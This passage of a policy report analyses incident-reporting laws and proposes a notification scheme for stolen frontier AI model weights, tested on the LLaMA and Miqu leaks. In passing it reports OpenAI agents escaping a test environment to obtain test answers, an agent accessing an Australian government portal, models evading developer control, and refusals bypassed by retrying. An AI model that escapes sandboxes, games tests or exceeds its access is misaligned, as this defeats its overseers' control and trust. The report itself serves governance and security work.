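| China, cyber incident measures of 2025 | Cyber incidents above a set severity | No injury needed, but severity depends partly on losses | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most other companies | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Not addressed |

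In the three American states, a developer that reports an imminent danger within 24 hours may do so to the police or another suitable authority.

### A theft that hurts nobody

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

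Under that condition, developers don't have to report most thefts while a warning would still be useful. Suppose an intruder copies a Californian developer's best model in March 2027, and the developer finds out in April. Nobody has been hurt, so the developer doesn't have to report the theft. In November the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The theft now fits the definition, but the developer's 15 days to report it start only when it discovers this. That could take a long time, because investigators would first have to work out which model the attacker used. The state might hear about the theft a year late, or never.

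The 24-hour rule does not close this gap, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt. The rule applies when a developer discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so, read literally, it could help prevent further injuries after a theft but not the first one.

Another category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", including more than $1 billion of damage to property, which can be intangible. The damage must come from an incident in which the model itself does something, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A model copying itself to an outside server might therefore qualify, but theft by a person would not, even if the model were worth more than $1 billion. A developer also could not count the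 fall in its own share price, because the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill excludes lost equity value from property damage.

The omission is odd because the same law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. They must also follow that framework. Nothing requires a developer to promise in its framework that it will report every theft of weights, but one that did so would have to keep the promise.

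Each report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena consider the harm threshold exceptionally high for such a light duty, and argue that developers should have to report model theft even when it has caused no harm. The threshold does keep the number of reports low, and a state emergency office may have little use for news of every intrusion. But Arnold and Llerena have the better argument, since a state could also limit reports by covering only thefts of the most capable models.

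### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat California's four categories, including the requirement that someone died or was injured. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028, but the act sets no such delay for incident reports.

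Both laws shorten the normal deadline to 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. This trigger is clearer than California's "discovering" and harder to postpone by investigating slowly. But the 72 hours never begin for a theft that has hurt nobody, so the trigger makes no difference in that case.

New York could fix this without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so the office could try to make developers report every theft of weights. A developer might object that the legislature had already defined which thefts must be reported, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

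Penalties in both states reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalty clauses cover only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as in California. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would not face these fines for failing to do so.

Even when a developer reports a theft, the news may not leave the country. California and Illinois may send reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. Before sharing anything, officials in both states must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, and a stolen model would raise all three. A foreign government would learn of the theft only if state officials chose to tell the federal government and it chose to pass the news on. New York allows sharing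 with "other governmental entities", which does not exclude foreign governments, but a state financial regulator would probably hesitate to notify one on that basis.

Other governments could not rely on published records either. All three states exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws. The states will publish yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but will anonymise and combine the incidents.

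### Europe's five days

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act defines an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. When model weights are quietly stolen, none of these has clearly happened yet. A regulator could argue that losing a valuable secret is serious harm to property, but the developer could reply that it still has the model.

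The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further by setting specific reporting deadlines. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show this another way. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, gives two of the deadlines. Signatories must report within two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach. BCLP attributes these deadlines to the Act, but for general-purpose models the Act requires reports only "without undue delay".

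The theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory to the Code should report it within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This makes the Code the most useful of the AI-specific rules for a government that wants to hear about thefts that have not caused harm. However, the Code is built on the Act's duty to report "serious incidents", so a reluctant developer could argue that the Act's definition still applies and that it need not report a theft until harm has occurred. This argument would be less useful to a developer that counts as a cloud company, since the NIS2 rules would also require it to give a warning within 24 hours.

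The Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, so an American company might have to tell EU authorities about a theft that no law required it to report to the US government. It is less clear whether this duty covers a model the company has not yet released in Europe. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so regulators and developers have had little time to settle the question in practice.

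act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports two other points from the Commission that would matter after a theft. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission also expects developers to keep continuous records, because information about how an incident began is scattered and easily lost. A company that has overwritten its access logs may be unable to say whether an intruder copied anything, however willing it is to report.

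The Act is also the only one of the six that expressly provides for sharing information with other countries. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. They recommend that the United States and its close allies set up such sharing. The Article does not require sharing, however, and states would have to sign the agreements before a breach. Close allies could do that fairly easily, but a rival state probably could not, and would be left out even if it faced the same danger.

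### India and China: older rules with shorter deadlines

In April 2022 CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, ordered companies, data centres and public bodies in India to report many types of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them. These include unauthorised access to systems or data, data leaks, and attacks on AI systems. They must report even if nobody was hurt and they cannot show that the intruder copied anything. A data centre in India that found an intruder on the servers holding a frontier model would therefore have to report it within six hours, whereas California's SB 53 would not require a report of the same discovery there.

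The directions also require companies to keep system logs for 180 days. These logs would help investigators after a quick and clumsy theft, but would help less with the advanced intruders RAND described, who stay in a system for years.

China's national measures on reporting cyber incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set even shorter deadlines for incidents above a certain severity. Severity depends on the data taken, the people affected and the money lost. A theft of weights would meet the threshold if the developer valued them highly, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could again say that it had lost nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe separate guidance from September 2025 on emergencies in generative AI services, which sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and covers tampering with models. They think China's AI rules mainly address harmful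 content and security failures, not catastrophes. The national reporting measures also do not require Beijing to pass reports on to other states, even through the AI incident channel that Washington announced after its September 2026 summit with China.

These rules are broad and were written mainly for hacked networks and stolen databases, so an official who receives six-hour reports all day may treat a stolen frontier model as one more data leak. Many countries are in a similar position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own. It found that reporting duties mostly use channels borrowed from older regimes, and that four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Only 22% of the provisions it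 mapped were in binding law. It also cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found no duty to report near misses in the Californian or European rules.

### No general duty in Washington

The United States, home to many of the leading developers, has no general federal law requiring them to report a theft of weights. Members of Congress have proposed AI incident-reporting schemes since at least 2024, but the bills have stalled. According to Capitol News Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed the Illinois act that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many of them were captive to special interests. He was promoting his own law, so his explanation deserves some caution. A December 2025 executive order did not override the state laws because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the federal government generally cannot do so without an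 act of Congress.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and Forbes described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these requires companies to tell the government about stolen weights. An auditor might uncover a theft that the company had missed or hidden, but the government would learn of it only if the auditor were free to report it or the company agreed to report it itself.

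The administration's Super Intelligence Force is preparing its own reporting mechanisms. They will help other countries only if they are mandatory for companies and cover thefts that have hurt nobody. They could also affect the three state laws, which all let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent or stricter. That standard can be a guidance document rather than a law. If it kept the states' condition that a theft must cause death or injury to be reportable, a developer could satisfy both the states and the federal government without reporting a theft that hurt nobody.

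### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how reporting works in practice, although neither is known to have been a theft of frontier weights. The first is the July attack on Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had escaped from a test environment to get the test answers. The agents used two models, one of which had not been released.

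Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws, of which only California's was then in force, arguably would not require a report of such an event. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model use deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. They wrote soon after the event, when few details were public, so a fuller account might change the conclusion.

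Their broader criticism applies to stolen weights. A developer has to settle several disputed facts before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are meant to help establish the facts. A report that meets the legal minimum might contain little more than the date of the incident and a rough description. To warn other states, a government would also need to know which model was involved, how long the intruder had access and whether the danger was continuing.

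OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. If model weights are stolen covertly, there may be no other victim to disclose the theft first, and so no outside pressure on the developer to report it.

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent gained access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. None of the rules in the table would have shortened the gap between June and August, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI then took between ten days and six weeks to report the incident. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened that delay, but none applied. OpenAI knew which government to tell because the portal belonged to Australia. After a theft of weights, a developer would have no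 similar way to identify which governments to notify.

### A proposal for reporting before harm

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a US scheme with a broader trigger for reporting. It is modelled on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the system does not pose unacceptable risks, such as helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident.

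The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, or within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the system to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Developers would also have to report near misses, as in the industries Ortega used as models.

Stolen weights would often meet this definition even if nobody had been injured. Suppose a developer argues in its case that its model is safe to offer because the company monitors customers and blocks dangerous requests. The company can do neither once someone else has the weights, so the theft would invalidate that argument. But if the developer had argued only that the model was too weak to help an attacker, the theft would not affect that argument, and there might be nothing to report. A rule that explicitly covered weight theft would require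 a report in both situations.

Ortega limits the scheme to systems already in public use, but notes that developers could in principle write such cases for systems they use only internally. That extension would matter a great deal for weight breaches, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased, and other governments may not know it exists.

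## Deciding which weight breaches to notify and how fast

Even if developers report every theft to their own government, that government has to decide which ones to tell other states about. If it passes on everything, serious warnings will get lost among reports about old and harmless models. If it waits until someone has used a stolen model to cause harm, the warning will come too late. It also has to act before it knows much, because the first evidence of a theft may be only an odd pattern in a traffic log.

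### A trigger that does not wait for harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors take them in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the incident in scope, or does it belong to an excluded field such as military use?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
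4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and how severe is the harm?
6. Do countries need to coordinate to contain its spread?
7. Does it cause irreversible harm with consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness?

There are three possible results: escalate, alert (share information or offer help) and discard.

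The third criterion matters most for weight breaches. One of its conditions is met when someone has exfiltrated the weights of a model whose abilities, without safeguards, would significantly increase the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained. Such a theft directly triggers escalation even if it has hurt nobody. The other two conditions are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a developer's loss of control over its system.

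The team argues that acting before harm occurs is justified when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the event and the harm that follows. Weight theft fits the last condition well, because the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next, and a hospital under attack sees the damage without knowing about the theft. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warn that a rule requiring confirmed harm may delay escalation of such cases until it is too late to intervene.

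The team tried the criteria on ten real incidents, then changed details of each to see when the result changed. Five incidents resulted in escalation, including a state-backed espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, and two resulted in alerts. The team discarded the other three, including the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets, which it thought would have been the most severe of the ten without the military exclusion.

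It also identified four patterns that cause existing rules to miss incidents:

- Some rules require confirmed harm, as California's SB 53 does for stolen weights.
- Some assess each incident separately, so small harms never add up.
- Some set legal tests that a developer cannot apply to its own data, such as whether an incident infringes fundamental rights.
- Some look for a single event when the harm is continuous, such as the effect of chatbots on users' mental health.

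The second pattern could also hide a thief who takes a model in ten slices, one every six weeks. The proposed framework links incidents with a shared technical cause only if they occur within about 30 days, so a rule for weights would need a much longer window.

None of the ten incidents was a theft of weights, so the study offers little evidence of how well that trigger would work. Read literally, the criteria might even exclude such a theft at the first step, because an employee who copies a file onto a drive needs no help from AI. Ten cases is also a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. In one paper, they say a wave of sexual deepfakes escalated under the severity criterion, but in a longer companion paper they say it escalated because it spread across borders. The study makes a good argument for a trigger that applies before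 harm occurs, but officials would need a more specific test for weights.

### A draft decision instrument for weights

The decision instrument below is an original draft that no government or organisation has adopted. Like Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, it has a list of events that always require a notice and four questions for other events. Answering yes to any two of the questions also requires a notice.

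Officials would first ask whether someone without permission could now hold a usable copy of the weights. An intruder who had enough access to make a copy would count. Officials need this screening test because two of the four questions are about the model, not the event. For a developer's best model, the answer to both might be yes even when there has been no breach, so without the test every phishing email would require a notice.

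A government would have to notify without further questions if someone has probably taken a usable copy of a model that, with its safeguards removed, could do either of these things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack on a large organisation's network from start to finish without human help.

The second item needs a practical test, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates models for the British government, already runs a similar one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes simulated networks that a model must attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-protected bank.

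Officials should decide whether a model belongs on the list when its developer finishes testing it. After a theft, both the developer and the government would have a reason to play down what the model can do.

For all other breaches that pass the screening, officials would answer four questions:

| Question | Answer yes if |
|---|---|
| 1. Has someone taken a usable copy? | This is more likely than not |
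| 2. Does the model have a dangerous capability? | Without safeguards, it would substantially help a non-expert to cause mass casualties or disrupt essential services, or nobody has tested whether it would |
| 3. Is there no equivalent open-weight model? | On the day of the breach, no open-weight model matched it in tests of its most dangerous abilities |
| 4. Is spread or use abroad likely? | There is a specific sign, such as a public post, an offer for sale or a trail leading to a foreign group |

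Question 2 sets a lower bar than the always-notify list and treats an untested model as dangerous. For irreversible harm, Gomez and colleagues similarly start from the worst case that fits the early evidence and revise it later. Question 4 requires a specific sign because almost any stolen file could be used abroad. None of the questions is about who took the weights or why, since officials will rarely know this at the start.

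### Four hypothetical breaches

Changing a single fact in each of these invented cases reverses the result.

| Breach | Result | Changed fact | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a developer's flagship model whole | Notify: the model is on the always-notify list | Complete logs show that the transfer failed a third of the way through | No notice |
| A thief takes an encrypted copy of the same model without the key | No notice: the copy is unusable | Two days of logs are missing from the server that holds the key | Notify: yes to 2 and 3 |
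| Unexplained data leaves servers holding a new and dangerous model | Notify: yes to 2 and 3 | An equivalent open-weight model came out last month | No notice: yes to 2 only |
| An employee takes home a two-year-old model | No notice: yes to 1 only | The developer had given it extra training in engineering viruses, which made it dangerous | Notify: yes to at least 1 and 2 |

In the flagship case, a thief with only a third of the model cannot run it. The result would be the same if the model narrowly failed to qualify for the always-notify list, because officials would still answer yes to questions 1, 2 and 3.

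The encrypted copy is harmless only while the key stays safe, and the thief can keep the file for years. The developer should therefore tell its own government about the theft, even though no notice to other states is due. If the key later leaks, officials would have to reassess the theft under the instrument.

The unexplained outflow requires a notice even without proof of theft, because proof may never come and the model is both dangerous and unmatched. Most false alarms would arise from this kind of case.

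These questions can require a government to notify other states of a leak that nobody needs to worry about. If the employee posted the original version of the two-year-old model online, the answers to questions 1 and 4 would be yes, and the government would have to send a notice. Such notices would do little harm, since the leak is already public. If they became common, drafters could require at least one of the two yes answers to come from question 2 or 3.

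### When open-weight models catch up

A stolen model loses much of its importance once anyone can download an equally capable one, whereas stolen plutonium is as dangerous ten years later as on the day of the theft. For example, *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A criminal would gain little by stealing a closed model that could do no more than that.

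Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability, from external data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
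| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

On these figures, a thief who stole a new closed model on its release day in January 2027 might have an advantage until sometime between May and August. If the thief stole it in September instead, the answer to question 3 would probably be no.

The rule should not specify a number of months, however, because the lag depends on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched only a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests, but such attacks are closer to what a thief might want a model for.

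A past lag may also be a poor guide to the next one. AISI says that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. It also says that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match them. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

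Officials should therefore compare test results for the ability that makes the stolen model dangerous. None of the estimates is specific to biology, so a small gap in cyber ability would not show that an open-weight model could match a stolen one in designing a virus. An open-weight model can count as equivalent even if its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by retrying.

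Question 3 refers to the day of the breach because some advanced intruders stay in a system undetected for years, far longer than any of these lags. If officials instead compared the stolen model with the open-weight models available on the day of discovery, the answer would usually be no for the thieves who hid longest. A late notice is less useful as a warning, but it lets other states re-examine old attacks that they could not explain.

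The always-notify list would also become outdated. Gomez and colleagues suggest reviewing their immediate triggers regularly and point to the annual review of prohibited practices under the EU AI Act. At the current pace, an annual review could leave an ability on the list for months after it became freely available, so a review every six months would be better.

### When a notice is worth its cost

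A simple test compares the harm a notice is likely to prevent with what it costs. A government should notify when

p × r × H > C

where p is the probability that the breach is real, H is the expected harm if it is, r is the share of that harm that a notice would avert, and C is the cost of notifying. C includes lost contracts, the time of officials abroad and the risk of alerting the thief. It is not multiplied by p because the government incurs it even if the alarm is false.

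Suppose, for illustration, that the expected harm from a theft is $2 billion, a notice would avert 5% of it, and notifying costs $20 million. If the theft is certain, the notice averts $100 million in expected harm, so notifying breaks even when the probability of theft is 20%.

| Probability that the breach is real | Expected harm averted | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | No |
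| 10% | $10 million | No |
| 20% | $20 million | Break-even |
| 50% | $50 million | Yes |
| 90% | $90 million | Yes |

If a confidential message to other states' contact points cost only $4 million, the break-even probability would fall to 4%. Governments can therefore send cheaper notices on weaker evidence.

Under this test, a notice also loses value as open-weight models catch up, because H should include only the harm that those models do not already make possible. Suppose the stolen model is six months ahead and H falls in proportion to the remaining lead. At a cost of $20 million, the break-even probability rises from 20% with six months left to 40% with three and 60% with two. With less than about five weeks left, the notice is not worth sending even if the theft is certain.

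A government that counts only harm to its own country will notify less often. If a tenth of the harm would occur at home, a notice could save the country at most $10 million, so the government would have no reason to spend $20 million to send one. If every government decided this way after a breach, other states would receive few warnings. Governments have more reason to agree on a fair threshold in advance, when none knows whether it will send or receive the next notice.

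Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, and an official could justify almost any decision by making H ten times larger or smaller. The test is more useful for designing the rule than for deciding a particular case.

### When the clock should start

A deadline could run from the first credible suspicion, from the end of the official assessment or from confirmation of the theft. In an invented case, engineers notice on 1 March 2027 that a large amount of data has left the servers holding an important model. Officials finish their assessment on 5 March, and investigators confirm the theft on 26 March.

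| Clock starts at | 24-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline | "As soon as possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion, 1 March | 2 March | 4 March | No date |
| End of assessment, 5 March | 6 March | 8 March | No date |
| Confirmation, 26 March | 27 March | 29 March | No date |

Setting the deadline at 72 hours instead of 24 delays the notice by two days, while starting the clock at confirmation instead of suspicion delays it by 25 days. "As soon as possible" sets no date in any row of the table.

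Waiting can still have some value. Gomez and colleagues cite the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when an action cannot be undone and its effects are uncertain, keeping the choice open until more is known has value. Gomez and colleagues conclude that assessors should not downgrade an incident too early. The same argument also gives some reason to wait before sending a notice, because a government that later corrects a warning cannot make other states forget it.

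The cost test can show when waiting is worthwhile. Using the earlier figures, suppose there is a 30% chance that the breach is real. Notifying immediately has an expected net benefit of $10 million ($30 million of harm averted, minus the $20 million cost). The government could instead wait ten days, learn the truth and notify only if the theft is real. If the late notice would avert 2% of the harm instead of 5%, the expected net benefit of waiting is $6 million, so the government should notify now. If it would avert 4%, the benefit is $18 million, and waiting is better. Waiting is better only if a little over half of the notice's value survives the delay. That seems unlikely if the thief is still copying files or has just moved them to a rented server, since other states could act on a warning within hours.

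A staged system reduces the need to choose. The proposed deadlines are:

1. The developer tells its government within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect that someone could have copied the weights.
2. The government notifies other states within 24 hours of that report if the breach is on the always-notify list. Otherwise it has 48 hours to answer the four questions and another 24 to send any notice that they require.
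3. The government sends updates when important facts change and withdraws the notice if the alarm proves false.

In the March example, if the engineers had good reason to suspect at 6 p.m. on Monday that the weights had been copied, the developer would have to report by 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The government would have to notify other states by Wednesday evening if the breach was on the list, or by Friday evening if it was not on the list but still required notice. These deadlines would apply even if the assessment was unfinished, and officials would have to answer the questions using the evidence they had. If the government learned of the theft from its own intelligence service or from abroad, its deadline would run from that moment.

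The only exception should be for a government that needs to protect a source or follow the thief. It could postpone the notice once, for up to 14 days, if a senior official recorded the reason at the time. The 14-day figure is a judgement, but without a fixed limit a government could use the exception to stay silent indefinitely.

### False alarms, missed thefts and discretion

If the notification deadline runs from when a breach is suspected, states will send some false alarms. Suppose 40 suspected breaches a year pass the screening test and four of them are real. If officials were about as accurate as those who assessed fictitious outbreaks under Annex 2 in 2009, they would notify three of the four real thefts and about 18 of the 36 false alarms. Only one notice in seven would concern a real theft.

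Whether this is acceptable depends mainly on how much each notice costs. With the illustrative figures above, three notices of real thefts would avert $300 million of harm. Sending all 21 notices would be worthwhile at $4 million each ($84 million in total) but not at $20 million each ($420 million).

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more real thefts, and nobody can recover the weights afterwards. A better approach is to make false alarms less disruptive by separating suspicions from confirmed or probable thefts, much as Gomez and colleagues distinguish an alert from an escalation. The notifying state would share a suspicion as a confidential alert, asking recipients only to prepare, for example by checking that their contact points are available. It would call for disruptive measures, such as emergency patching, only after a confirmed or probable theft.

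Fixed rules will still sometimes lead to the wrong decision. They might require a notice about a harmless old model, or require none about a model with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. An official with discretion could correct both mistakes, but could also decide that a theft discovered just before a company's stock-market listing was not worth reporting. Other governments could not tell whether that was an honest judgement or a cover-up. If the rules set fixed questions, other governments could at least ask later how the official's government had answered each one.

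A government should therefore be free to send a notice that the instrument does not require, but not to withhold one that it does. Question 2 leaves the most room for evasion, because honest experts may disagree about what counts as substantial help. The instrument treats an untested model as dangerous, so a developer would gain nothing by skipping dangerous-capability tests to avoid having bad results to report.

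## Testing the rules on the LLaMA and Miqu leaks

Meta lost control of the weights of LLaMA in 2023, and Mistral lost control of Miqu in 2024. These are the best-documented leaks of capable models, so they are a fair test of the existing rules and of the draft decision instrument. But both were leaks, so we can learn little from them about covert theft, where a warning would matter most. No public evidence suggests that either model had the dangerous abilities that would put it on the always-notify list.

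### LLaMA, February to March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gives their sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Meta licensed the models for noncommercial research only and decided case by case which researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories around the world could download them.

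On Friday, 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the LLaMA models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Torrent users download files from each other's computers, so there is no central copy to take down.

The leaker mistakenly left a working download link to Meta's own server among the torrent's files. It was apparently the personal link that Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), found the link and publicised it, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put a full copy of the models online elsewhere. The four models took up 219 gigabytes and, according to his posted notes, took 98 minutes to download.

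Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by comparing the link with its list of approved applicants. If so, the company had good evidence of the source within days, but The Verge reports that Meta refused to answer questions about the leak's authenticity or origin. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* notes that Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be filing takedown requests. In a statement quoted on 7 March in The Guardian's *Will Meta’s massive leak democratise AI* (2023), Meta defended its release strategy and acknowledged only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

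On 6 June, 95 days after the leak, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They argued that Meta should have expected the models to spread because they had so little protection. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what risks it had assessed beforehand, and whether it was tracking copies and misuse. Other governments would have wanted much of the same information in a notice.

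### Miqu, January 2024

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. The uploader's model page, *miqu-1-70b*, offered three versions of 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes. All were quantised, meaning someone had rounded the weights to fewer digits so that the model would run on cheaper machines.

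Outsiders did not know for certain whose model it was. The upload page specified the prompt format used for Mistral's models, and people wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". A page of users' test results, *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, has an entry dated 29 January that already labels the model Mistral Medium, a closed model. Dataconomy (2024) reproduces a post from the next day with the same guess. Others suspected that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, since it had released an earlier model, Mixtral, through a torrent with little explanation.

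Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and had finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first language model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the company seemed to have no plans to have the files removed.

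### Old models by the standards of 2026

The research paper *LLaMA* reports that the model's 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being a tenth of the size. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public. But it could only continue a piece of text, because Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation. Many users thought it was no good for several days, until Presser changed some settings and got it to write a convincing autobiography of a Star Trek character.

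Miqu was more capable. The Decoder reports that in most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

Neither leak would attract much attention now that anyone can download GLM 5.3, which can attack unpatched software. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six computing operations per parameter for each token of text. Training the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is roughly 180 times as high.

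### Four triggers, two leaks

The table applies each trigger as if it had existed at the time and covered AI models. For NIS2, it also assumes that the developer counts as a cloud company in the EU. The answers use only what someone could have known within 72 hours of each leak. Mensch posted at about the 72-hour mark, so his information is available only at the end of that period.

| Trigger | LLaMA, 3–6 March 2023 | Miqu, 28–31 January 2024 |
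|---|---|---|
| CPPNM Article 5 | Doubtful: Meta had apparently given the leaker access | Unclear at first, then probably met: an employee leaked a customer's copy |
| Early Notification Convention | Probably not met: the weights crossed borders, but their significance was uncertain | Probably not met: the same doubt, and at first no identifiable notifying state |
| NIS2 significance test | Arguable: no disruption, but possibly the loss of a trade secret | Arguable: the same, but for an old model already shared with customers |
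| Draft decision instrument | Notify: yes to all four questions | Notify: yes to at least questions 2 and 4 |

Article 5 of the CPPNM covers an "unlawful taking". The link in the torrent suggested that Meta had approved the leaker. If so, the leaker obtained the weights lawfully and broke the licence only by passing them on. A government could argue that everyone who later downloaded the model without approval took it unlawfully, but this stretches the meaning of "taking". The term fits Miqu better, because the customer's employee probably had no right to remove the employer's copy. Until 31 January, however, it was still possible that Mistral had released the model itself, in which case nobody had taken anything. A clause that covered disclosing a usable copy without permission would have applied to LLaMA almost immediately.

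The LLaMA leak easily meets three of the Early Notification Convention's four conditions, since the developer was under US jurisdiction and the weights had escaped and crossed borders. The fourth, that the release "could be" significant for the safety of another state, is again harder to judge. On 6 March, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in his newsletter that such models had "broadly unknown capabilities" and that spreading more of them increased the chance of someone finding a dangerous one. A cautious government could have sent a notice on that basis, while a reluctant one could have replied that the likely harms were spam and phishing, which criminals already managed without LLaMA.

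The same doubt applies to Miqu. In addition, until someone identified the developer, no government could be sure that the model came from a company under its jurisdiction. France might have asked Mistral, but it had only rumours as evidence.

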